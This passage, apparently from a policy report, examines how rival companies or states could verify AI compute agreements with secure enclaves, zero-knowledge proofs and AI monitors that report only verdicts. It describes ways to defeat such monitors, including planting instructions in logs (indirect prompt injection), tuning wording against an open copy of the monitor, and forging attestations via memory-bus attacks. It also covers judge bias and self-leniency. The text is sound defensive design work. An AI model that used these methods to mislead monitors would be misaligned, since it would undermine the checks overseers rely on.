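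Newer hardware has removed most of this slowdown. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same workloads with and without enclave protection on a machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips. Protection slowed trained models by about 1–3% when the software was configured well and by 30–40% when it was configured poorly. Training on all eight chips slowed by 10–13%, because the chips had to encrypt the large amounts of data they exchanged. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company, and they measured only speed and assumed the protection was secure. An AI monitor that reads logs is a trained model, so the 1–3% figure is the relevant one for A and B.

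*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the first trial between separate organisations, in 2024. The nonprofit OpenMined worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, to run a test in a secure enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud. The setup was meant to keep a model's weights private for Anthropic and a set of biology questions private for the institute. Each provided a fake version of its material so that a researcher could write the test code without seeing the original. Both organisations then reviewed and approved the code, the enclave ran it, and only the researcher who had proposed the test received the result.

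Approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. The computers took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that to transfer the files, run the test and return the result, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

In place of real secrets, the 2024 trial used GPT-2, which anyone can download, and a five-row dataset from a public collection. The institute could also see the model's architecture. Harack (2026) says in *AI Verification* that the approach could be applied at scale today. OpenMined was more cautious in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, acknowledging that the trial didn't protect either organisation's actual secrets.

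A trial with real secrets followed in 2026. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model whose weights are private. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested it with prompts that no model had ever processed, covering weapons, cyberattacks and other dangers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate evaluation with its own private prompts. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts.

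This was a significant advance, but AVERI still had to trust Google. The enclave ran in Google's cloud, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. Gemini also depended on proprietary functions that the engineers could not easily replace, so nobody outside Google could inspect all the code or check it against the approved list. Trask and colleagues disclose these gaps and say that AVERI knew about the code problem and accepted it, but a direct competitor might not have accepted it.

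### What a valid attestation can miss

An attestation covers only what the chip measured. The security firm Trail of Bits found 28 problems, eight of them serious, in the enclave system that runs AI features for WhatsApp. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the system loaded some configuration files after taking the fingerprint. A malicious insider at Meta, which owns WhatsApp, could have used those files to make the enclave run harmful code while the attestation still looked correct to users. The findings led to fixes.

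For A and B, the measurement must therefore include the prompt, the threshold and every other setting that could change the verdict. At least one commercial service already works this way. Microsoft publishes an attestation policy listing the approved versions of the model, the supporting software and the system prompt, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026).

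Somebody also has to read all the code. NCC Group (2025), a security company, used ten consultants and 100 person-days to review Private AI Compute, Google's system for processing phone users' data privately in the cloud. The review didn't cover the underlying enclave platform, which uses AMD chips. B would need a comparable effort for the monitor's software, and would have to repeat some of it after each update. A smaller program would be easier to inspect, as a simple processor is in a warhead detector.

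Like a commitment, an attestation is no evidence that A's logs are true, so B still needs to check them in other ways, such as counting chips and re-running randomly chosen work. Attestation also won't reveal a hidden flaw in the model that both companies missed, because the flawed model has the fingerprint they expect.

### When the chip maker belongs to one side

An enclave protects its users as long as the machine's owner and the chip's manufacturer don't work together against them. A hospital that rents a server can reasonably assume they won't, but this assumption is much less reasonable for China if the machine belongs to an American AI company and the chip comes from Intel, AMD or Nvidia, since all of them answer to the same government. Anyone who obtained the manufacturer's certification keys could produce a valid attestation for a program that never ran. American officials would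 have the same worry about a Chinese chip.

The machine's owner may be able to forge attestations without the manufacturer's help. In 2025, researchers published several attacks in which someone with access to the inside of a server adds a small, cheap device between the processor and its memory. The memory is encrypted, but on these chips the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted text, and attackers can use such patterns to recover secrets. One of these attacks, TEE.fail, worked on the latest Intel and AMD server enclaves. According to SecurityWeek, it also broke the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips, which depends on those enclaves. An owner who could forge attestations could run any monitor and still show B the right fingerprint.

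Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope for its products. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and announced that it planned no fix. It did release protections in December 2025 against a different flaw that also required physical access, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. The security expert Bruce Schneier disagreed with the manufacturers' position, writing in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

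When researchers disclosed TEE.fail, The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used it outside a laboratory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that the attacks are harder in a well-guarded data centre because the attacker has to install something on the machine. But if the data centre belongs to A, the guards give B little protection because A employs them. A and B could rent a machine from a cloud company that neither controls, which may be good enough for two businesses. The United States and China would struggle to do the same, since most of the largest cloud companies are American or Chinese.

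Harack similarly thinks that enclaves are probably good enough for work of low or medium sensitivity, including commercial models, but that it might be foolhardy to rely on them against a determined effort by the United States or China.

### Building a chip that rivals can trust

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers how rival states could come to trust a security chip that checks what AI chips are doing. They could examine an existing design, preferably an open-source one, but a state might still fear a weakness too subtle for the examination to find. For example, many experts suspect that the US National Security Agency planted such a weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard for generating random numbers. The states could reduce this fear by designing a new chip together and making each side justify every choice, much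 as Britain and Norway did with their warhead detector.

If the states can't cooperate that closely, each could build its own chip to the same specification. Every output would pass through both chips, and the device would lock if they disagreed. A hidden flaw in the American chip could then change the answer only if the Chinese chip had a matching flaw. The two chips would still need a casing that both states trusted, perhaps one country's enclosure inside the other's.

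Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the whole audit separately on two kinds of enclave. This raises B's confidence in the verdict, because B can rely on whichever enclave it trusts. But A has to put its secrets into both, and a flaw in either could expose them.

A factory may not follow even a good design, so Aarne and Petrie propose that representatives of both sides watch production, assign finished devices to customers at random and examine perhaps one device in every thousand in detail. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, this sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. The chance would be over 99% with 5,000 tampered devices, but only 1% with ten. Sampling is therefore a good defence against a huge secret training job, which would need many altered chips, but not against the theft of a model, which might need only one.

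### A data centre that both sides guard

Another approach is to control who can touch the machines. Harack describes a secure neutral data centre that both sides oversee, where commitments would link the checks to work done elsewhere. If A and B were states, the procedure would be much like the one Cankaya proposes for a sealed evaluation facility. Hardware that B trusts would record commitments while A's jobs ran. A would later bring its data to the neutral site, where machines would check it against those commitments. The agreed monitor would then examine the data, using B's secret tests if necessary, and only the agreed answer would leave the building.

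Guards from both states would watch the machines, so neither state could open one and attach a device unnoticed. Joint guarding would also make a flaw in a chip less dangerous. A chip that secretly copied A's data would need a way to get the copy out, and the building's only outside connection could be a very low-bandwidth one for verdicts. A chip could still falsify the verdict, which is a reason to run each check on machines from both countries and compare the results.

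A's own software could commit to false records, so A's data centres need recording hardware, such as the cable devices that Cankaya and colleagues propose.

Choosing where to put an evaluation facility is difficult. Cankaya's sealed facility would sit inside the monitored state's data centre, so model weights would never have to leave the site. A shared building elsewhere could serve several states and might be easier for everyone to inspect, but each state would have to send some of its most valuable secrets to a place where its rival also has guards. The country that hosts the building could also seize it. The designers could limit the damage by bringing in only a little data at a time and having the machines erase their keys if anyone breaks in.

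### Replacing trusted hardware with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical version for checking that a warhead is genuine. A grid of detectors behind the warhead counts the neutrons that pass through it. The host secretly preloads each detector with the count it would need to reach an agreed total with a genuine warhead. If the total is 1,000 and a genuine warhead would add 300 to a detector, the host preloads 700. Every detector then reads about 1,000 for a genuine warhead, so the inspector learns nothing about its shape. To stop the host from adjusting the preloads to suit a fake, the inspector randomly decides which set of detectors goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the item under test. In 2016, researchers demonstrated the idea with arrangements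 of metal cubes.

The mathematical version could let A run the monitor on its own computers and prove that it calculated the verdict correctly. A would convert the calculation into a polynomial, an expression built from powers of a variable, so that any false step would produce the wrong polynomial. Two different polynomials whose highest power is one million can agree at no more than a million points, so if the check uses a point chosen at random from 2¹²⁸ possibilities, a false calculation has less than a one in 10³² chance of passing. A would also mix in random values so that the points it reveals contain no information about its logs.

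B would not need to trust the chip maker, the data centre or A's staff. This guarantee is much stronger than an attestation, but it requires far more computing. Schnabl and colleagues describe one such system for AI models as orders of magnitude slower than their approach. In 2024, Haochen Sun and colleagues reported proving one pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. Without the proof, the same pass takes roughly a second on a modern AI chip. A monitor that reads long logs and writes out its reasoning would need a great many passes.

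| Method | What B has to trust | Extra computing for the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave in A's data centre | The chip maker, and A's staff not to tamper with the machine | About 1–3% on recent chips |
| Enclave in a neutral data centre | The joint guards and the recording devices | Similar, plus the cost of building and guarding the site |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics, the proof software and the recorded inputs | Typically hundreds or thousands of times more |

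Another limitation of zero-knowledge proofs is that the party making the proof normally has to see all the inputs. This works for the basic deal between A and B, where both know the monitor and only A's logs are secret, but not for a test with secret questions, because A would have to see B's questions to prove how its model answered them. Other kinds of cryptography can compute on data from two parties without revealing either party's data to the other, but they also require a lot of computation for large models.

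A and B could use zero-knowledge proofs only for small, important steps, and use an enclave for the parts that need a language model. For instance, A could prove that the chip-hours in its committed logs add up to the total it declared. This proof would take little compute because it only involves simple arithmetic.

### What rivals could use now

Two companies could run an attested monitor today. The chips are on sale, the software exists, and the Gemini trial showed that a developer and outside evaluators can both keep real secrets while using them. The remaining work is largely reviewing code and negotiating terms. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also working with OpenMined on private evaluations and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

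Rival states would have to wait longer for such proof. In 2025, *Verification for International AI Governance* judged that states could not yet verify rules about what happens inside data centres, but could probably do so after five years of serious effort. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most useful for treaties were the least mature. One is a meter built into AI chips to count their calculations, which could take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Ansari also argues that treaty hardware should make tampering evident but need not prevent it. This is easier to achieve, but it helps more with cheating than with theft, since a state that finds evidence of tampering may already have lost its secrets.

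States could begin with a partial system and strengthen it later. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. International inspectors originally focused on sites that governments declared, and Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite their visits. Governments then gave inspectors much stronger powers to look for undeclared sites.

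## Letting an AI read secrets and report only a verdict

An attestation can prove to B which program read A's logs, but the two companies still have to choose the program. They could write a fixed test, or have a human inspector read the logs in a secure room instead. They could also let an AI model read everything and report only a one-word verdict.

### Fixed tests, human inspectors and AI inspectors

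A fixed test is a program that follows rules its authors wrote in advance. Both companies can read every line of it, and it can be built to keep nothing once it stops. But it finds only what its authors thought to look for. Without a rule for adding related jobs together, it would pass all five parts of a large job that A had split up.

A human inspector might notice that each part started where another had stopped. But the inspector would also remember how A trains its models, and might one day work for B. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting how much human auditors can pass on, perhaps even by physically isolating volunteers. An AI model could follow the same clue, and its operator could then erase everything it had read.

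| Inspector | Can both companies examine it beforehand? | Can it follow an unexpected clue? | What does it keep afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test | Yes, line by line | No | Nothing |
| Human | Only the person's record and connections | Yes | Whatever the person remembers |
| AI model | They can copy it and test it, but can't predict all its answers | Yes | Nothing, if the operator erases it |

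When Baker and colleagues compared these options in 2025, they thought it unclear when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough, and they expected problems with logistics and cybersecurity. They therefore developed their methods on the assumption that only fixed tests might be available. Scher and Thiergart had imagined two countries jointly building an "evaluations bot" that would experiment on a model and retrain it to see what it could do. In 2024 they guessed that AI able to work at length on secret data and output only a harmless result was one to four years away. Such an AI would need to be competent, trustworthy and hard to trick.

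### Agreeing on the model and the question

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general design called a trusted capable model environment. An AI model reads several parties' secrets, keeps no memory and may output only permitted answers. The parties jointly choose the model, the prompt, and the permitted inputs and outputs. In the simplest example, two people want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. Each enters a whole number, and the model, prompted to pick the bigger one, can output only "first" or "second".

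The design must meet three conditions. First, the model must retain nothing between runs, so it can't repeat A's secrets to a later user or treat A differently because of an earlier run. Second, information must flow only along agreed routes, and the parties must be able to verify that the right model, prompt and limits are in place. Third, the model must be trustworthy and capable enough for the task.

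Shumailov and colleagues thought engineers could only partly meet these conditions in 2025. For example, the enclaves on Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips had no built-in way to guarantee that the model kept nothing, so operators would have had to take steps such as switching the power off between runs. In their most extreme version, engineers would build an open model into a chip, X-ray the chip to compare it with its blueprints, and run it in a cage that blocks radio signals. With enclaves, A and B also have reason to prefer an open model, because they can't fully inspect one whose weights are secret.

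Secure multi-party computation, an existing cryptographic method, has the same aims. The parties exchange encrypted messages according to a protocol and learn only the final answer. Its privacy depends on mathematical assumptions, and sometimes on the parties not colluding, whereas the model environment depends on less certain judgements about a model and the machine around it. But the parties first have to express their question as a circuit of simple logical steps, which is easy for "Did A's total exceed the limit?" and close to impossible for "Were these two jobs part of one project?"

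They could instead run a whole language model under such a protocol, but this is extremely slow. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites a system that takes about five minutes per token with a seven-billion-parameter model, so a 200-token answer would take almost 17 hours.

Zero-knowledge proofs have a similar limitation. The properties people most want to check in an AI agent's code, such as whether it follows data-handling policies, are too open-ended to encode easily in a proof (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026). *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves a stricter limit for checks that depend on an outside judgement, such as a doctor's opinion or a laboratory test. If a drug company claims that its secret molecule passed a test, a buyer who wants to repeat the test has to submit the molecule, and so has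 to know what it is. The paper shows that no general method can avoid this problem, even if the buyer has far more computing time than the original check took.

One way around this is for the judge to sign each answer. The company can then prove that it holds genuine signed answers without revealing the molecule, but the judge still sees the molecule and everyone has to trust the judge's signature. An AI model has an advantage over a human expert here because its judgement is a computation. A could in principle prove what the agreed model answered, though this would take the large amount of computing described earlier. The proof would not show that the model's judgement was sound.

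### Writing the question for A and B

Shumailov and colleagues give the example of a regulator who wants to know whether a business stores passwords unencrypted, but the business doesn't want to reveal its code. The two sides agree on a model and a prompt that tells it to answer YES only if the business stores private data in a way that would endanger customers after a break-in. The model can read the code and the database but can't change anything. It can output only YES or NO, and both sides receive a notice if the answer is YES.

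Sending a notice only when something is wrong may suit a regulator with thousands of businesses to check. It suits rivals less well, because B couldn't distinguish a clean month from one in which A had unplugged the machine. A and B should therefore both get a signed answer every time. Their agreement might look like this:

| What they agree on | Their choice |
|---|---|
| Model | One open model that both have inspected and tested |
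| Allowed inputs | A's job list, as numbers and fixed categories, and its safety test records |
| Allowed outputs | "Compliant", "violation" or "unclear" |
| Schedule | One run a month for each company |

The prompt could read:

> Read the job list and the test records. Treat two jobs as one if the later job started from weights that the earlier job saved. A job is large if it used at least one million chip-hours. A test matches a job if it used the agreed requests on the model that the job produced. Answer "violation" if any large job has no matching test. Answer "compliant" if every large job has one. Answer "unclear" if the records don't settle the question. Write nothing else.

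A small ordinary program between the model and the outside world would block any output except those three words. The model can answer "unclear" instead of guessing when A's records are incomplete. A could exploit this by keeping poor records, so the deal should set how many "unclear" months in a row lead to an inspection.

### How much a verdict can reveal

Information theory puts a ceiling on what B can learn from the answers. One bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. If B receives K answers, each chosen from m permitted ones, they can reveal at most:

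K × log₂(m) bits

A single yes-or-no verdict reveals at most one bit, but a year of daily verdicts can reveal 365 bits, and many encryption keys are only 256 bits long. If the monitor could read A's key and B could choose the questions, B could ask each day whether the next bit was a 1 and have the whole key after 256 days. A trillion-byte model file would be much safer, since copying it at that rate would take about 22 billion years.

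| Arrangement | Most it can reveal in a year |
|---|---|
| One of three answers, once a month | 19 bits |
| 40 questions with four permitted answers, once a year | 80 bits |
| A yes-or-no answer every day | 365 bits |
| 40 questions with four permitted answers, every month | 960 bits |

The limit of 40 questions comes from *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026), which describes a working AI auditor for private code. The auditor runs in an enclave and answers an outsider's questions with only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A session of 40 questions can therefore reveal at most 80 bits, so leaking a 256-bit key would take at least four sessions. A and B would need one limit that covers the whole year and another that covers all of A's rivals together, because the rivals could pool their answers.

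In Rowstron's design, the audited party sets the number of questions and how many times the auditor may consult the files for each one. A could set both so low that the auditor can check almost nothing. Rivals should fix these numbers in their agreement.

A limit on questions protects large secrets much better than small ones. For example, B could find out the month of A's next release with four yes-or-no questions. The best protection is to fix the question as well as the number of answers, as A and B do with their monthly prompt. Fixing the question also reduces the total leak, because a predictable answer carries little information. If there were a 1% chance of a violation each day, independent of other days, a year of daily verdicts would reveal, on average, roughly 30 bits of information about compliance.

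Response time can also reveal information, because longer answers usually take longer to generate. Duddu and He make the model produce the same number of tokens every time, then discard the padding. Rowstron suggests a constant response time, such as 20 minutes, although the prototype doesn't include one.

### What models have managed so far

In 2025, Shumailov and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a simple task with an exact answer. They generated a thousand random graphs, each with 5 to 25 points, and asked the model to check a proposed colouring. A correct colouring uses three colours and gives linked points different ones. When the model approved a colouring, it was right 83% of the time (its precision), but it approved only 14% of the correct colourings (its recall). Its overall accuracy was 35%. These figures imply that about 73% of the colourings were correct, so a program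 that always answered "yes" would have been right about twice as often.

The prompt may have been partly to blame. Its instructions numbered the colours 1 to 3, but its example numbered them 0 to 2, so a model that took the instructions literally could have rejected correct colourings. A and B could easily make a similar mistake, but their trial on cases with known answers should catch it.

The prompt also told the model not to produce code, though Shumailov and colleagues noticed that the model succeeded more often when it wrote a program to check the colouring. Gemini 1.5 Flash is long out of date, but it still makes sense to leave exact checks to ordinary programs. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that colourings produced by models often look plausible but leave out a point or break the rule on a single link, and it uses a fixed program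 to check every link. In the A and B deal, a program could add up the chip-hours, and the model could judge which jobs belong together.

Rowstron's auditor had a task closer to real monitoring. It examined the code behind 21 published computer science papers and checked five general properties, such as whether the code implemented the system in the paper. As a control, Rowstron gave it the wrong code for some papers, and reports that it correctly distinguished matching from mismatched code. This is encouraging, but the code was already public and its authors had no reason to deceive an auditor. The prototype could also send some of the material to a commercial model outside the enclave, and the audited party chose that model. B would be unlikely to accept a monitor if A chose the model that reads the logs.

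Duddu and He tested how easily secrets could be extracted from models. They ran three open models with seven to nine billion parameters in an enclave and let them answer in free text. Without defences, hostile questions extracted secrets word for word in 49% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the task. They then trained the models to resist such questions and added a second model to check each answer and rewrite any that revealed a secret. Leaks fell to 5% or less. The models' scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests fell by 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points, and one model became much worse at finding what several private lists had in common. A typical checked answer took about 11 seconds, or about 40 if it needed rewriting.

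The true leak rate could be higher because, as Duddu and He acknowledge, they counted only leaks of secrets that software had marked in advance. The software looked for names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers, which leaves out A's most valuable secrets, such as a training method. The test for paraphrased leaks also used the same model as the defence, Qwen3-8B, so both could have missed the same leaks. A filter that lets out only three words gives A a firmer guarantee than any amount of training, because it limits the leak even if the model is completely fooled.

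There is some evidence that people will confide in an AI go-between. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, had 344 people negotiate the sale of a fictional web domain in pairs. In half of the experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then interviewed the buyer and the seller separately and proposed a revised deal. Pairs adopted the proposal 87% of the time, and people in this group were more satisfied with their final agreement. But the participants' secrets were fictional, and the pairs could always keep their original deal. A company that lets a monitor read its logs risks exposing real secrets and being accused of cheating.

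### When the rule is vague

Some rules, such as one requiring an "adequate" safety test, have no exact right answer. Shumailov and colleagues accept that nobody can fully prove their system correct, because ordinary language doesn't always translate into a precise mathematical function.

Human inspectors would have to interpret the same vague words, but with an AI monitor, A and B can settle much of the argument before anyone reads the logs. They could write 50 imaginary cases, agree on the right verdict for each, and keep rewriting the prompt until the model returns those verdicts. If they can't agree on a case, they disagree about the deal itself, and it's better to learn that before one side accuses the other of breaking it.

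A and B could also turn more of the rule into code. *Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate regulations into checklists and decision trees that a computer can run. The system identifies the evidence, applies the rules and reaches a decision. It also checks its own code for logical consistency. The paper reports more accurate and better-supported assessments in tests on privacy and data protection. For A and B, "adequate" might become "at least 500 requests, on the final model, with no more than 10 failures". That is easier to check, but A could meet all three conditions with a weak set of requests, so some judgement is still needed.

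The deal can also limit the damage from a wrong verdict. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) presents an economic model of inventors and investors who bargain through AI agents in enclaves. It concludes that spending caps and minimum acceptable terms preserve most of the benefit even when the agents make mistakes. Similarly, a "violation" verdict could trigger a closer inspection of A and leave the deal in force until the inspection ends.

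### Text planted in the logs

A writes the records that the monitor reads, so A could plant instructions in them. A job description might include the sentence "An inspector has already confirmed the test for this job", or a direct order to ignore missing tests. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The output filter wouldn't stop this, because "compliant" is a permitted answer.

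Rowstron thinks it isn't feasible to keep such text away from the auditor without making the audit worse, so he relies on deterrence. The auditor and the audited party both sign a running fingerprint of everything the auditor reads. If A plants an instruction, it becomes part of a record that A can't later deny or alter. This protects B less well than it might, because A keeps the files and only A can decrypt the auditor's detailed report. A court could order a company to open them, but nobody could easily force a state to do so. Rivals would need to agree beforehand on who can demand the full record.

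Strict input rules would remove many of the opportunities to manipulate the monitor. For example, a job list made up of numbers and fixed categories has little room for persuasive prose. Where the monitor needs free text, such as a description of a safety test, the deal could treat any instruction addressed to the monitor as a violation in itself.

An open model makes this attack easier. Shumailov and colleagues warn that adversaries can use their own copy of the model to search for inputs that mislead it. A could try thousands of wordings in private and put only the most effective one in its logs. Keeping the model secret isn't a complete solution, because B still needs to inspect it. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties might openly vet some details of a verification method and keep others confidential. A and B could approve several models and prompts, then pick one combination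 at random after A has committed to its logs. A would have to find wording that worked on most of the combinations.

### When the verdict comes without reasons

If the monitor reports only "violation", A can't tell which job triggered the report or whether the monitor misread a record. Governments may also reject such a system. In September 2025, Donald Trump proposed an AI system to help verify the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection regime. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that member states are unlikely to accept "black box" judgements of their compliance. It recommends treating the system's output as a lead for people to follow up. The state concerned would receive a notice with explicit reasons and have time to reply in writing before any formal consultation.

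An explanation is much longer than a verdict, so it can leak more secret information. *L3M* (2026), a design for AI agents that handle private material, uses the general result that if all the secret information has to pass through a message of fixed length k bytes, the recipient can learn at most 8k bits of it, whatever they do with the message afterwards. At one byte per character, a 1,000-character explanation could carry up to 8,000 bits, enough for 31 encryption keys of 256 bits each. A human could read every explanation before it was released, but might miss information that a compromised model had hidden in its choice of words.

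But A and B don't need the same explanation. A already knows what its own logs contain, so the monitor can give A its full reasoning without exposing A's secrets, as long as it leaves out B's private test questions. A can then point out any record the monitor misread. Rowstron's auditor does something similar by encrypting its detailed report so that only the audited party can read it.

B could receive a reason from a short agreed list, such as "no test on record", "test used a different model" or "job list incomplete". A list of 16 reasons adds at most four bits to each verdict, or 48 bits over a year of monthly reports. Baker and colleagues describe a range of options, from a bare yes or no to all of the intermediate results. One option in between is to release a fixed amount of extra information about what needs further scrutiny.

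A verdict of "compliant" is harder for B to question, because only A has seen the reasoning, and A has no reason to contest the verdict. The monitor could report to B what share of A's chip-hours it could account for, in bands such as "under 90%" and "over 99%". It could also seal its full reasoning for an agreed arbitrator to open in a dispute, so that B could challenge the verdict without reading A's logs.

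## Testing whether a monitor model is neutral

Even if A and B agree on a monitor model, prove that it ran and limit what it can reveal, B may still suspect that it favours A. The monitor might come from the same developer as the model it tests, or from a country with a stake in the result. Its supplier might also have hidden something in it.

Election observers face similar suspicion. The code of conduct that accompanies the Declaration of Principles requires them to be politically impartial and show no preference for any party or candidate. A mission can check an applicant's past statements and party membership, but it can't send the same observer back to the same polling station with the parties' names swapped. A and B can run this test on a model because they can run an exact copy as often as they like.

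A monitor is neutral between companies A and B if it gives the same conduct the same verdict whichever company did it. It doesn't have to find equal numbers of violations. If A breaks the deal three times and B once, a monitor that reports two violations each is biased against B. A monitor that decided every case by coin toss would also treat both companies alike, so the companies need to measure its error rates as well as its neutrality.

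### The swap test

To test for neutrality, A and B can change who seems to be responsible and keep everything else the same:

1. They write 400 case files describing training jobs and test records, including many borderline cases.
2. They make a twin of each file in which only one thing differs, such as the company's name, the language or the stated author of the work.
3. The monitor reads each file several times, always in a fresh session, and its most common answer counts as the verdict.
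4. The companies count the pairs with different verdicts and note which company each difference favours.

Suppose they swap the names and 30 of the 400 pairs get different verdicts, 22 in A's favour and 8 in B's. If the name made no difference, each of the 30 would be equally likely to favour either company, and a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time, so B would have good reason to reject the monitor. A split of 15 to 15 would suggest that the monitor is unreliable but not biased. Even if no pairs differ, the name could still be changing up to about 0.75% of verdicts, so the test can't rule out a small bias.

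The twins also have to be believable. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) gave four models opposing national accounts of 109 historical events and asked which account was correct. For events involving the United States and China, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini chose the American account 81% of the time. The model rejected both accounts in 7% of cases when each was labelled with its country, and in 43% when the labels were swapped, perhaps because an obviously Chinese account labelled "USA" made no sense. The models are old now, but the design problem remains. A and B should invent cases that could have happened at either company, and they should swap every clue to the company's identity, including the names of data centres and the style of job labels.

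Telling a model to be fair is a poor substitute for testing whether it is. When Salnikov and colleagues instructed GPT-4o-mini to give an unbiased answer, its preference for the American account rose from 81% to 83%.

Labels can strongly affect a model's judgments on matters of taste. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), text by Claude scored 60% in one overall preference comparison when labelled correctly and 18% when labelled as Gemini's. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) used 4,800 statements written by four models. The models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, agreed with the statements less when the prompt attributed them to "a person from China".

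A and B could easily reduce this problem by removing names from the logs when the monitor doesn't need them. A model may still identify a company from its writing or its way of working, so the companies should run the swap test on the files as the monitor will see them.

### Models that judge their relatives

Same-family bias is a judge model's tendency to favour outputs of models from its own developer or lineage. It could affect the deal if the monitor has to grade the answers A's model gave in a safety test.

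*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie et al., 2026) tested the neutrality of judge models in September 2026, using four open-weight families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family answered 194 prompts. A judge from each family then picked the better answer in every pair, once in each order, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge rated its own answers.

How often a judge model supports its own family's answers depends on the quality of those answers as well as on any bias. The Qwen judge supported Qwen's answers 16 percentage points more often than it supported other families' answers, but Qwen's answers were the best of the four, and the other judges also favoured them. The Yi judge showed no such gap because Yi's answers were the weakest, and their low quality cancelled out the judge's bias. Across the four families, this gap had a correlation of 0.95 with answer quality.

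Awuni and colleagues instead kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. They compared how much the Yi judge supported Yi's answers with how much the other three judges supported them.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Same-family lift | Naive measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54% | 51% | 3 points | 6 points |
| Qwen | 62% | 54% | 8 points | 16 points |
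| Gemma | 54% | 46% | 8 points | 6 points |
| Yi | 50% | 42% | 8 points | 0 points |

Every family did better with its own judge, by an average of 6.7 points. The effect remained after the researchers accounted for which answers two human experts preferred, although the experts agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons. Familiarity may be part of the explanation. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, token by token, and accounting for this reduced the effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity caused the bias, because good text might be both easier for a judge to predict and rated more highly.

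The order of the answers mattered even more. Judges picked the first answer 78% of the time, and reversing the order changed the winner in 55% of comparisons. A monitor that reads A's and B's records side by side could have the same bias, so it should read them separately or in both orders.

These four families date from 2024, and some newer models have shown no such favouritism. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (October 2026) tested judges on answers from two small models, one Qwen and one Granite, acting as dental hygiene coaches. Neither the Qwen judge nor the Granite judge met the criterion for favouring the model from its own family. *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* (November 2026) had GPT-5.6-luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5 grade the same answers from five systems. Both judges ranked the systems in the same order, and the GPT judge gave the Claude answers a bigger lead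 than the Claude judge did.

One might still want a monitor from the same family as A's model because it could understand that model better. Denamganaï (October 2026) found mixed evidence for this in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, which studies tools made of two models trained together. One describes a monitored model's internal activity in English, and the other reads the description. The reader had to use the description to pick a true account of a conversation from a set of false ones. As a control, Denamganaï replaced the reader with one from another family. For Qwen2.5-7B, the replacement did no worse than the original reader. For Gemma-3-12B, the original reader did better when the true account appeared in its original wording, although no reader did well at the task. Both monitored models are old, and the control measured skill rather than favouritism. If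 A argues that only a monitor from the same family can monitor its model properly, B can fairly ask for a comparison on that model.

B therefore can't assume that a monitor from A's family is either biased or neutral. The lift in the September experiment also came from choosing the better of two answers, so it doesn't translate directly into a rate of wrong "compliant" verdicts. The companies would have to measure that rate using their own test answers and judges from several families.

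### Models that judge their own work

A developer can save time by asking a model to judge its own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and found that they judged more leniently when the work was their own. All ten models are now old; the newest was GPT-5.

In the main coding experiment, a model wrote patches for real software bugs and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The researchers then ran the software's own tests to see which patches worked, and measured how well the ratings separated those patches from the failing ones. A score of 1 means that every working patch got a higher rating than every failing one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

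| How the model saw its own patch | Separation of good from bad patches |
|---|---|
| In a fresh session, as a user's message | 0.99 |
| In its own previous message | 0.92 |
| In the reply it was still writing | 0.89 |

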